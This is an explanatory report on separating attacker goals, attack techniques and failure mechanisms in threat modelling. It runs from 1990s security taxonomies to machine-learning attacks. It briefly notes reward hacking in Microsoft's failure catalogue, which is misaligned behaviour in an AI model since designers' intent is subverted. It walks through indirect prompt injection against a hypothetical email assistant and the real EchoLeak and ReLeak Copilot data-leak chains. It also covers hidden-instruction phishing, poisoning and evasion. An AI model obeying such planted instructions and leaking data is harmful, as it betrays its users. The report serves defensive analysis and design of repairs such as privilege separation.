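# Separating tactics from techniques in AI threat modelling: attacker goals, attack methods and failure mechanisms

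## What the attacker wants, what the attacker does and why the system fails

Threat modelling means studying a system to find out what could go wrong and what to do about it. Engineers often begin before the system is built, and they repeat the work as the design changes. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well enough.

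When the danger is an attack, "what can go wrong" covers several kinds of fact. A bank worried about theft of its customers' data has to record what the thieves want, what they do to get it, and what weakness in its systems lets them succeed. That weakness belongs to the systems and would be there even if no thief existed. Some security catalogues separate these facts better than others. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs government-funded research centres, publishes two such catalogues: ATT&CK, on intruders in computer networks, and ATLAS, on attacks against AI systems, which MITRE (2023) modelled on ATT&CK.

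### The terms

A motive is what the attacker wants from the whole operation, such as money or secrets. A tactic, in ATT&CK's sense, is the short-term goal of one step in an attack, such as gaining access or removing data. A technique is a kind of action used to pursue that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of it. A procedure is the exact way someone carried out a technique in one case, down to the wording of an email or the name of a file.

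The US standards agency NIST defines these words differently. Its *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* treats all three as descriptions of an actor's behaviour, with the tactic as the most general and the procedure as the most detailed. The definitions above run from why an attacker acts to how, and a more general description does not always explain why. "Attack by email" is more general than "an email with white text on a white background", but neither describes the attacker's goal. A catalogue that sorts by generality alone can therefore list a broad method where a goal should be.

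The vocabulary of failure comes from reliability engineering, where the usual reference is Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Electropedia's *failure* (2015) defines a failure as the "loss of ability to perform as required". A failure mode is the way the failure occurs, and Electropedia's example for a valve is "does not open". A failure effect is the consequence of the failure, inside or beyond the failed item (Electropedia's *failure effect*, 2015). A failure mechanism is the process that leads to the failure. Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015) includes logical processes as well as physical and chemical ones, so the term can apply to software. The commission has since marked that version of the entry obsolete, but IISE's *Z94.16*, a glossary for industrial engineers, has nearly the same wording. If rust jams a valve and the cellar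 floods, the rusting is the mechanism, the valve's failure to open is the mode and the flood is the effect.

Security people more often speak of a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker can exploit or an accident can trigger. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from official documents. Some cover only weaknesses that somebody could exploit, while others include those that an event may "accidentally trigger". A vulnerability exists even when nothing goes wrong, whereas the failure mechanism is what happens inside the system when the weakness is exploited or triggered.

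### Five attacks on AI systems

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of the field, covers most of the attacks relevant here. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the model. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the model's own user. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block.

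The other three also threaten older systems that only sort or predict. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as when a vision system classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Attackers once sent Gmail millions of emails in an attempt to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to work out its architecture or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues say that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows these details can prepare stronger ones. Stealing a model can therefore be an attacker's final goal or a tactic for achieving another goal.

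### The email assistant

Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant that can read incoming mail, search the company's files and send messages. A sales employee asks it to summarise the new mail. One message is from a stranger and looks like a routine enquiry. It also contains an instruction, written in white on a white background below the signature, to find the price list for the current tender and send it to an outside address. The assistant writes the summary and also forwards the confidential price list, without anyone at the company having clicked on anything.

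| Level | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | What does the attacker ultimately want? | Money: a rival bidder will pay for the prices |
| Tactic | What is this step for? | Removing data from the company |
| Technique | What kind of action is it? | Prompt injection |
| Sub-technique | Which form of it? | Indirect, through an email |
| Procedure | How exactly did it go? | This message, with this wording in white letters and this address |
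| Vulnerability | What weakness was there beforehand? | An assistant that reads strangers' mail can send any file to anyone |
| Failure mechanism | Why does the system give way? | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data, and its mail tool has too much permission |
| Failure mode | What does the system visibly do wrong? | It sends out a file that no employee asked it to send |
| Effect | What harm follows? | The rival learns the prices and the company loses the tender |

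In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs found a similar attack on a real product, Microsoft's office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make Copilot leak data even if the victim never opened it. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attacker's text got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts and the rule that strips out links. The software then automatically requested an image through an approved Microsoft domain, and that request carried the stolen data out. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known exploitation against customers.

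*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks that chain into four parts: an email from outside, Copilot's access to the company's content, a model that follows instructions in the text it retrieves, and a way for data to leave. Each part can look legitimate on its own, since the product is meant to receive mail and look up documents. The invented company's price list likewise leaked only because two faults were combined in an assistant that could send mail and also followed the order in the stranger's message.

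### Changing one thing at a time

Attackers can use hidden text for different goals. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes samples that the security firm Barracuda collected. In one, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action to its summary, with new payment details for a supplier, so that an employee would wire the money to the attacker. In another, a job application contained hidden instructions for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under three goals: leaking private information, making the system produce false or harmful output, and making it useless, for example by ordering it to begin a long background task before it answers.

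The invoice case uses the same technique as the original case, but the tactic, failure mode and effect are new. The failure mechanism also changes, which is easier to overlook. A false summary doesn't require the ability to send anything, so the mail tool's permission is no longer involved. A company that had removed the send function would have prevented the leak of its prices but still paid the false invoice.

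An attacker who wants the same price list could instead email the employee. The email has a password-protected attachment, which ordinary mail filters struggle to inspect, and gives the password in the message. The employee opens the attachment and gives away a login, which the attacker uses to sign in and copy the list. The motive, tactic and effect are the same as before, but the technique is now phishing. The system fails because the employee is deceived and the filter can't inspect the attachment, while the assistant works as it should. An attacker can also combine the two methods. Barracuda analysed one campaign whose emails carried this kind of attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the assistant, which could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. An analyst who classified that campaign only as "prompt injection" would overlook the attachment.

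The same failure can happen without an attacker. A supplier writes in good faith, "please send us the current price list", meaning the public one. The employee asks the assistant only for a summary of the day's mail, but the assistant treats the supplier's sentence as an instruction, finds the tender prices and sends them. Because nobody attacked, there is no motive, tactic, technique or procedure to record. The vulnerability, failure mechanism and failure mode are the same as in the original case, and the damage may be just as great.

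Official definitions differ on whether they cover this kind of accident. NIST's most common definition of *threat source* covers both "intent and method" aimed at a vulnerability and situations that trigger one by accident. The supplier's email fits this definition, although it combines the attacker's goal and method. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws outside adversarial use from their taxonomy. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but a company working through such a catalogue will not find the supplier's email in it.

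### Technique and failure mechanism

People use "prompt injection" to mean both what the attacker does and why it works. MITRE's ATLAS lists *LLM Prompt Injection* as a technique in which an adversary crafts malicious prompts; in the sub-technique *Indirect*, the prompts arrive through a separate data channel. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called prompt injection a "class of application vulnerability" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. On that account, developers create the vulnerability when they join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary separated the two. Vassilev and colleagues combine both meanings, defining prompt injection as an attack that exploits this joining of trusted and untrusted text.

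The mechanism is fairly well understood. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes all of them through the same layers of the network. Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never runs the data. A language model has no separate place to put the data. Developers can put markers around an email or warn the model about it, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes both as useful practice, not a hard security boundary.

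David C doubts that anyone will ever close the gap completely and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The term fits the email assistant well because it covers both the confusion and the privileges.

Technique and mechanism can also occur separately. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as distinct events. If the assistant ignores the stranger's hidden instruction, the attacker has used the technique but the system has not failed. In the honest supplier's case, the system failed although nobody used an attack technique. A detector that spots injected text therefore measures what attackers are sending, not whether the model would have obeyed it.

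The attack method and the failure mechanism need separate labels when somebody has to decide what to fix. One label may be enough for counting incidents. The two are understandably merged, because attacks are often named after the weakness they exploit, and it is hard to explain an injection without mentioning the missing boundary between instructions and data.

### What changes quickly and what a repair can reach

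Attackers can pursue one goal in a great many ways. LLMail-Inject, a public contest in attacking an email assistant, drew 461,640 submissions, according to *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026). The contest's four scenarios had only two goals, which were to make the assistant send an email to the attacker and to make it reveal a budget. The organisers fixed those goals in advance, so the number of submissions doesn't show how long real attackers keep the same goal.

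Copilot's history is better evidence on that point. In December 2026, eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new attack chains by which an email could make Copilot leak data. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarises the three exit routes as an image address, a link to a saved file and a piece of code. Microsoft closed all three chains between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers know of no real attacks. The goal and the broad technique, an instruction inside an email, were the same as in EchoLeak, and most of what was new was in the details of how the data got out. One product is thin evidence, but it suggests that "methods change quickly" is truest of procedures and the narrower techniques.

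Defenders who focus on those details fall behind. The security firm SpecterOps complained in *What's in a name?* (2017) that many tools for ordinary networks looked for an attacker's particular file names and server addresses and missed the technique behind them. David C warns against filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. Goals are a steadier guide to what to protect and watch for, because rivals will still want the company's tender prices next year, whatever way of extracting them is available then.

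A repair has to act on the failure mechanism. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* starts from a weak design in which a single agent reads untrusted mail and can also send mail. The paper splits the work between two agents. A Reader without privileged tools turns each email into a short structured summary, the system checks the summary's format, and an Actor that can send mail sees only the checked summary. This cuts the direct path from a stranger's text to the send function, however the stranger words it. David C recommends a similar rule, that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

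Both repairs change the permissions and leave the model as easy to confuse as before. They would block the email assistant's direct path to a leak, whether the message came from the attacker or the honest supplier, because both leaks needed the send tool. They help less with the false invoice, because the Reader's summary could still include a fake payment notice. Barracuda's advice to have a human approve payments and changes to suppliers' details is the better remedy there. Neither repair helps against the phishing email, because the assistant had no part in it.

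## Early security taxonomies and the problem of viewpoint, 1994 to 2004

In the 1990s, security researchers were already arguing about how to separate attackers, methods and weaknesses. They mostly studied flaws in operating systems and break-ins on the early Internet. Each group used its own terms, so one organisation's records were hard to compare with another's. Several researchers tried to solve this with a taxonomy, a scheme that divides a subject into categories and sets out how they relate.

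### What a taxonomy had to do

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, worked from six requirements in a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no item belongs to more than one, and exhaustive, so that every item belongs somewhere. They should also be unambiguous and repeatable, so that different people put the same item in the same category. The scheme should be logical enough for people to accept, and useful for understanding the field. Howard and Longstaff didn't expect any scheme to meet all six requirements fully, especially with data as imprecise as security reports.

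Most earlier schemes did badly by this standard. One handbook listed 24 kinds of computer crime, with viruses and logic bombs as separate entries, although a virus can contain a logic bomb (code that lies dormant until some event sets it off). William Cheswick and Steven Bellovin's 1994 book on firewalls used only seven categories. Two, stealing passwords and social engineering, are things an attacker does. Bugs, authentication failures and protocol failures are flaws in the system, while denial of service is an outcome. If an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password and uses it to shut down a server, the attack fits at least three of the seven. Sharper definitions wouldn't remove this overlap, because the categories describe different aspects of an attack.

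Some authors therefore asked only one question. Frederick Cohen sorted attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial. Most attacks fit one of these categories, but the category doesn't identify the attacker's method. Others asked several questions and recorded an answer to each. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, used data from an intrusion experiment and classified techniques separately from results. Technique and result are then two axes, or independent questions that the classifier answers for every intrusion. Each intrusion gets one label on each axis, so the classifier doesn't have to choose between technique and result.

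### Whose intent?

Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, had already used three axes, but to classify flaws rather than attacks. They documented 50 real flaws and sorted them by how each one entered the system (which they called genesis), when it entered and where in the system it was.

| Axis | Where the 50 flaws fell |
|---|---|
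| Genesis | Malicious 10, intentional but not malicious 8, inadvertent 32 |
| Time of introduction | Development 38, maintenance 3, operation 9 |
| Location | Operating system 35, support software 11, applications 1, hardware 3 |

These numbers don't show how common each kind of flaw was. Landwehr and colleagues picked old cases that were already public, partly to avoid helping attackers, and warned readers not to generalise from them.

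On the genesis axis, a malicious flaw is one that somebody put into the system to do harm. For example, a programmer might add code to a cash machine so that the PIN 9999 works with any card. An inadvertent flaw is an ordinary bug. The largest group of these in Landwehr and colleagues' taxonomy, with ten cases, was programs that failed to check their input properly. Intentional but non-malicious flaws come from features that somebody wanted, such as a maintenance shortcut that also lets intruders in.

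Intent always refers to the person who introduced the flaw. A thief who gets in through a programmer's mistake has exploited an inadvertent flaw, however malicious the thief. The axis is meant to help defenders decide where to direct their effort. Code reviews and testing find mistakes but are much less likely to stop a saboteur on the staff. Against sabotage, Landwehr and colleagues suggest more trustworthy programmers and more penetration testing. In the email assistant example, the stranger's malice has no bearing on the genesis of the weakness. The developers meant the assistant to be able to send mail, so its excessive permission is intentional but not malicious.

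Even with the question fixed in this way, some flaws were hard to classify. A covert channel is a path that carries information in a way the designers never intended. For instance, one program might signal a secret to another by changing how long a shared component takes to respond. Landwehr and colleagues concede that such a channel should perhaps count as inadvertent, but they class it as intentional but non-malicious because it often arises from resource sharing that the designers did want. A language model's tendency to treat data as instructions is similarly hard to classify, because it is unwanted but comes with the intended ability to follow instructions in ordinary language.

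In *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (2005), Weber, Karger and Paradkar agree with John Howard that viruses don't belong in a list of flaws, because the flaw is whatever let the virus in. This objection affects most of the malicious branch, where nine of the ten cases were viruses or other Trojan horses (programs that look useful but abuse their user's rights). It also shows how easily something an attacker makes can end up in a catalogue of weaknesses.

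Taimur Aslam, who built a rival scheme, complained that people classifying flaws can seldom know a programmer's motives. Weber and colleagues accept this for databases of past flaws, but they argue that intent still determines which detection methods will work. Their example is a tool that checked whether programs tested the size of numbers supplied by users. It found many accidental flaws, but it couldn't tell whether a test used the right limits. A programmer planting a backdoor could therefore defeat the tool by adding a meaningless test.

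### One flaw, several classes

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, judged security taxonomies by the standard of biological classification. In biology, each species has its own place in the classification, and two animals of the same species always belong in the same place. Bishop and Bailey applied the existing security schemes to real flaws and found that one flaw could get several different labels, all of them correct.

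One of those flaws was in xterm, a program that opens a terminal window on Unix computers and can save a session to a log file. On many systems xterm ran with full privileges and could write to any file, so it checked that the user had permission to write to the named file before opening it. But Unix looks up a file name afresh each time a program uses it. Between the check and the opening, an attacker could delete the log file and make its name point to the system's password file. Xterm would then write the attacker's text into the password file, allowing the attacker to create an account with full control of the machine.

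In the 1970s, the Protection Analysis project sorted operating system errors into about ten classes. Under that scheme, the xterm flaw falls into a different class from the viewpoint of each of the three parties involved.

| Viewpoint | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The xterm process | Improper change | The file behind the name changes between the check and the use |
| The attacker's process | Improper deletion | The attacker can remove the link between name and file while xterm depends on it |
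| The operating system | Improper indivisibility | Checking permission and opening the file should be one uninterruptible step |

The label also depends on how abstractly the flaw is described. RISOS, another 1970s project, sorted operating system flaws into seven classes. At the level of single system calls, the xterm flaw is an inconsistent check, because two successive calls don't confirm that the name still refers to the same file. More generally, it is a race condition, whose outcome depends on which of two processes acts first, and RISOS has a class for such timing errors. At the most general level, it is a logic error, because the system lets someone delete something that is in use.

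Differences in viewpoint are a more serious problem than vague wording, because two analysts can understand a flaw perfectly, follow the same scheme and still classify it differently. The scheme isn't repeatable even though neither analyst has made a mistake, and their counts of each class won't match. The two meanings of "prompt injection" arise in the same way, since MITRE takes the attacker's view and David C takes the developer's.

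Weber and colleagues handle the problem of viewpoint by always classifying flaws from the viewpoint of the flawed system and treating the operating system as one of its lower parts. Any scheme can adopt a rule like this, as long as it states it. They don't try to remove the problem of levels. When two programmers misunderstand a badly specified interface between their components, either component could be at fault and repairing either might work, so Weber and colleagues let the flaw have two classes. This suits their purpose of guiding the makers of tools that search code for flaws. It is less convenient for someone counting flaws, who has to decide whether to count this one once or twice.

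### From attacker to objective

Howard and Longstaff wanted to describe whole incidents, so they needed one scheme that covered both the attacker and the weakness. Howard had built an earlier taxonomy while analysing 4,299 incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center between 1989 and 1995, as he describes in *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998). Longstaff worked at the centre, which the US defence research agency DARPA set up to handle Internet emergencies after a worm spread across the network in 1988.

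Their scheme is a chain of seven links. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and performs an action on a target, leading to an unauthorised result that serves the attacker's objective. The links also form three nested units. An event is an action on a target. An attack is an event together with a tool, a vulnerability and an unauthorised result. An incident is one or more attacks, together with the attackers and their objectives.

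| Link | Meaning | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who attempts the attack | Someone at the rival bidder (a "corporate raider") |
| Tool | The means of exploiting a vulnerability | The email with the hidden instruction (nearest category: "user command") |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that allows unauthorised action | Design: the model mixes instructions with data |
| Action | A step taken by a user or a process | Copy |
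| Target | What the action is directed at | Data: the price list |
| Unauthorised result | What the attack leads to | Disclosure of information |
| Objective | The purpose of the whole incident | Financial gain |

Most of the links are easy to fill in, but the tool is harder. The action is "copy" because Howard and Longstaff reserve "steal" for cases where the owner no longer has what was taken. For the tool, "user command" means a command that someone enters directly into a program, whereas the stranger's instruction was in a document that the assistant was reading for someone else. "Information exchange" covers social engineering, but there the attacker deceives a person rather than an assistant. Howard and Longstaff also found tools the most difficult link to define, because attackers have so many methods.

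This case involves two vulnerabilities, but the vulnerability link allows only one. The first is that the model reads rules and email as a single stream of text. This can fairly be called a design vulnerability, because it would remain even if the programmers implemented the design perfectly. The second is the mail tool's excessive permission, which is a configuration error if an administrator could have restricted the tool and a design error if the product had no setting for doing so.

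Howard and Longstaff's taxonomy separates the purpose of each step from the purpose of the whole operation, much as ATT&CK later did with tactics. Suppose a company's rival phishes a login and then uses it to copy the company's price list. Howard and Longstaff would record two attacks, the first resulting in increased access and the second in disclosure of information, with financial gain as the single objective. The taxonomy has only three other results: corruption of information, denial of service and theft of resources. None of the five covers learning how a network is laid out, although an intruder may spend days on it.

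That purpose appears in the list of actions instead. Howard and Longstaff define a probe as accessing a target "in order to determine its characteristics", and a flood as accessing a target repeatedly to overload it. Each definition combines a method with a goal. An analyst who records a flood as the action has already partly recorded denial of service as the result, so the two links aren't fully independent. Copying and deleting don't have this problem, since an intruder might do either for many reasons.

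The chain also goes straight from the vulnerability to the action, with no link for how the weakness led the system to misbehave. It covers accidents only partly, because an attack has to consist of intentional steps by an attacker. If an honest supplier's request made the assistant send out the tender prices, the scheme could record this as an event, with "copy" as the action and "data" as the target, but not as an attack.

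Richard Daigle, a US Air Force captain, sent out questionnaires on Howard's original taxonomy and the 1998 version. In *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, Daigle (2001) concluded that both were satisfactory and that respondents appeared to prefer the later one. But approval is weak evidence of repeatability, which has to be tested by having several people label the same incidents, as later researchers did with newer catalogues. Daigle also compared the taxonomies with the forms that incident response teams used, and found that the forms asked for only some of the necessary information.

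### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build computers that must keep working had already developed a vocabulary for the part that Howard and Longstaff left out. Their work on common terms began with a joint committee in 1980 and at first dealt mainly with accidents, such as broken hardware and programming mistakes. A 1992 book added malicious faults. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, classified both accidents and attacks in more detail. Carl Landwehr, the lead author of the 1994 taxonomy of flaws, was one of its four authors.

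They describe trouble in a system as a sequence from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, which is the event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and an error doesn't always lead to a failure, since the system may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it.

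The email assistant's model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data, which is a fault inside the system from the start. The stranger's email is an external fault that activates the first. The error is the state in which the assistant treats the stranger's sentence as an order, and the failure comes when the price list leaves the company. The failure mechanism, as the first section used the term, is the process that leads from the faults through the error to the failure.

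Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and an attack as a malicious external fault. The weakness and the attack are therefore described separately, so Bishop and Bailey's attacker and flawed process no longer have to share one label. In Avižienis and colleagues' example, running an exploit (a script that takes advantage of a weakness) is an external, malicious fault that occurs while the system is in use. The unchecked buffer it exploits is an internal, non-malicious fault introduced during development.

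Whether something counts as a failure, a fault or an error still depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. When one component fails, its failure is an external fault for the next component that relies on it. The repair described earlier splits the assistant into a Reader that summarises the mail and an Actor that can send it. If a hidden instruction makes the Reader produce a false summary, the Reader has failed, and the summary is an external fault for the Actor. For the company, which sees only the whole assistant, the summary is an error that may go no further if the format check catches it. Unlike the labels for the xterm flaw, these follow from a stated rule, so two analysts who agree on the boundary should agree on the word.

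Avižienis and colleagues classify every fault on eight axes, including whether it arose in development or in use, whether it is internal or external, and whether people or nature caused it. Each axis has two values, which would give 256 combinations, but they consider only 31 of them likely. Many of the rest make no sense because, for example, a natural event such as a power surge cannot have a malicious motive.

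Two of the eight axes concern the state of mind of the person responsible. "Objective" records whether that person meant to cause harm, and "intent" records whether they acted deliberately. A programmer who forgets to check the length of an input has made a mistake, which is neither malicious nor deliberate. A manager who leaves out a safeguard to save money has made a bad decision, which is deliberate but not malicious. The distinction matters because many vulnerabilities result from deliberate decisions made without malice. Avižienis and colleagues observe that developers may knowingly limit or omit a system's protections to reduce cost or make the system easier to use. Giving an email assistant permission to send any file to anyone could be such a decision.

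The two axes aren't completely independent, though. The paper applies "intent" only to non-malicious faults, because it treats the question as inapplicable when the objective is malicious. That leaves three groups: malicious faults, deliberate but non-malicious ones, and mistakes. These nearly match the groups in the 1994 genesis axis, which divided flaws by intention first and malice second. The larger change is that the labels, which in 1994 applied only to whoever had introduced the flaw, could in 2004 also apply to the outsider who exploited it. For the email assistant, an analyst could now record a malicious sender and a well-meaning developer in the same scheme. The honest supplier's request would also be an external fault acting on the same vulnerability, but a non-malicious one.

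## Sorting attacks on machine learning by goal or by failure, 2006 to 2025

By the mid-2000s, some spam filters and intrusion detectors were learning from examples as well as following rules engineers had written. Attackers had supplied some of those examples, which made data poisoning possible.

### Three axes for attacks on a filter

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) sorted attacks on machine learning systems along three axes, extending a scheme from 2006. They considered a classifier that labels each input as harmful or benign. A false negative is a harmful input that it lets through, and a false positive is a benign input that it blocks.

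| Axis | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker changes the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the classifier already makes |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs get through | Availability: legitimate use breaks down, usually because the classifier blocks benign inputs |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one particular input | Indiscriminate: any of a broad class of inputs will do |

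A poisoning attack is causative. In one example, a spammer plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends the filter's users a harmless message with the same words in a different order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words can't tell the two apart, so if it retrains on the harmless message, it learns to let the advertisement through. This is an integrity attack because spam then reaches the inbox. It is also targeted, because the spammer had one advertisement in mind.

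An evasion attack is exploratory. The spammer rewrites the advertisement, replacing words common in spam with rarer synonyms until the filter accepts it. Like the poisoning attack, this is an integrity attack and can be just as targeted, so the two differ only in influence.

Attackers can also poison a spam filter to make it block legitimate mail, which is an availability attack. If they fill their spam with words from ordinary business mail, a filter that trains on it will start to reject such mail. The word "poisoning" therefore describes a method without specifying the attacker's goal.

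In this report's terms, influence is closest to technique, although strictly it records what the attacker can change. The security violation is closer to a tactic. None of the axes covers motive. Barreno and colleagues mention an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's sales traffic, but on their axes this is only an availability attack.

They also formalised the separation by modelling an attack as a two-player game. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, which turns a training set *X* into a classifier *f* = *H*(*X*). In an exploratory attack, the attacker chooses only the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses the distribution the training data are drawn from. The total cost is the sum of *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*) over every input *x* in the evaluation data, where *f*(*x*) is the classifier's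 label and *y* is the true one.

Influence determines which moves the attacker has, while the other two axes determine the shape of the cost function *C*. The defender's costs are high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs. The same moves can be combined with any of these cost functions, so knowing the method isn't enough to identify the goal.

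Some results depend on the attack method alone. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training data can, in general, stop a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε if β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is about 9 per cent of the data. The bound holds whichever errors the attacker wants to cause, so Barreno and colleagues list the result under all four kinds of causative attack. They also discuss defences against causative and exploratory attacks separately. For instance, keeping the training data secret makes it harder for an outsider to work out which inputs the trained classifier will get wrong.

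The taxonomy fits some attacks less well. Its example of an exploratory availability attack is a huge spam campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. The filter makes no mistake here, because the replies aren't spam. The taxonomy also has no category for stealing information. Barreno and colleagues put a method for reverse-engineering a classifier under exploratory integrity attacks because they assume the attacker wants to find an input that will get past it. An attacker who copies a classifier to sell the copy doesn't clearly fit any category.

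### Microsoft's intentional and unintentional failures

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard later put attacks and accidents in one catalogue, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). They counted more than 200 papers in two years on attacks alone, and wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to have a common vocabulary for them. When they described a machine-learning failure to developers and lawyers, many matched it to a familiar software attack such as data theft.

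The catalogue has eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. An adversary causes an intentional failure by trying to subvert the system, whether to get a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. An unintentional failure occurs when a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

The intentional half is in effect a list of attacks, including poisoning, model stealing and perturbation, which is much the same as evasion. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know about the model, and whether the attacker breaks a technical rule of access. The last point matters to lawyers because computer-crime laws often depend on unauthorised access. Seven of the eleven attacks break no such rule, since submitting a doctored X-ray,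 for example, uses the system in the same way as submitting a real one.

The unintentional half is more mixed. In this report's terms, its six entries describe several different kinds of fact.

| Entry | Description | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system exploits a gap between the reward it was given and the one its designers meant | Failure mode, with its cause |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | Effect |
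| Distributional shift | The system can't adapt to conditions unlike those it knows | Failure mechanism |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an unaltered input that someone found by searching for hard cases | Failure mode, with its trigger |
| Common corruption | The system can't cope with tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Failure mode, with its trigger |
| Incomplete testing | Developers didn't test the system in realistic conditions | Human omission that leaves a vulnerability in place |

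These entries can all apply to one event, a problem Bishop and Bailey had earlier identified in another field. If developers test a driving system only in sunshine and it misreads a sign in fog, then incomplete testing, distributional shift and common corruption are all correct labels.

The two definitions also leave a gap. An unintentional failure is defined as a formally correct but unsafe outcome, which fits a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way. The definition doesn't fit a classifier that misreads a foggy photograph, because its answer is wrong, yet this kind of error, called common corruption, is on the unintentional list. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adopts Microsoft's divide and widens the accidental side to include ambiguous requirements, coding errors and flawed development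 tools, all of which can affect any software.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also describe the consequences of attacks and unintentional failures differently. They say that every unintentional failure compromises the "safety of the system", and they apply confidentiality, integrity and availability only to attacks. If the email assistant sends out the tender prices because of an honest supplier's request, the company has lost confidential data, but the catalogue can record that loss only when the attacker's email caused it.

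### Pairs that share a mechanism

Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which someone adds noise to an X-ray so that a model changes its prediction from normal to abnormal. They also report that ordinary noise, fog or a change in brightness makes image classifiers considerably less accurate. They classify the attack as an intentional failure and these other changes as causes of unintentional failure, but in both cases the model receives an input unlike its training data and performs poorly on it.

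Barreno and colleagues had already described what such pairs have in common. Many learning methods assume that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which they call the stationarity assumption. When it doesn't hold, good performance in training is weak evidence of good performance later. They note that real data sources often violate the assumption even without an attacker, and that attackers can easily violate it.

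A laboratory test of distributional shift shows that the failure mechanism depends little on intent. Researchers trained two agents in a simulated world until they could reach a goal without touching lava. They then moved the lava slightly, and the agents failed to avoid it. A saboteur who moved the lava by the same amount would have got the same result, but Siva Kumar and colleagues would then have had to classify the failure as intentional.

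Natural adversarial examples are harder still to place. They are unaltered images that someone has to find, usually by searching through many inputs for ones a model gets wrong. When a researcher does this to test a model, the failure is unintentional. The same failure becomes intentional if an attacker finds the image in the same way and submits it to get past a security check.

Still, deliberate attacks differ from accidental failures. Fog in an image isn't tailored to a model's weak points, whereas an attacker can calculate the noise that will do the most damage to a particular model. A model can therefore do well on foggy photographs and still fail against calculated noise. Barreno and colleagues also warn that hardening an algorithm against the worst case generally makes it less effective on average, so a defender has good reason to ask whether attackers are likely. Considering intent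 helps defenders estimate how often a failure will happen and choose tests, but intent is a poor guide to why the model failed.

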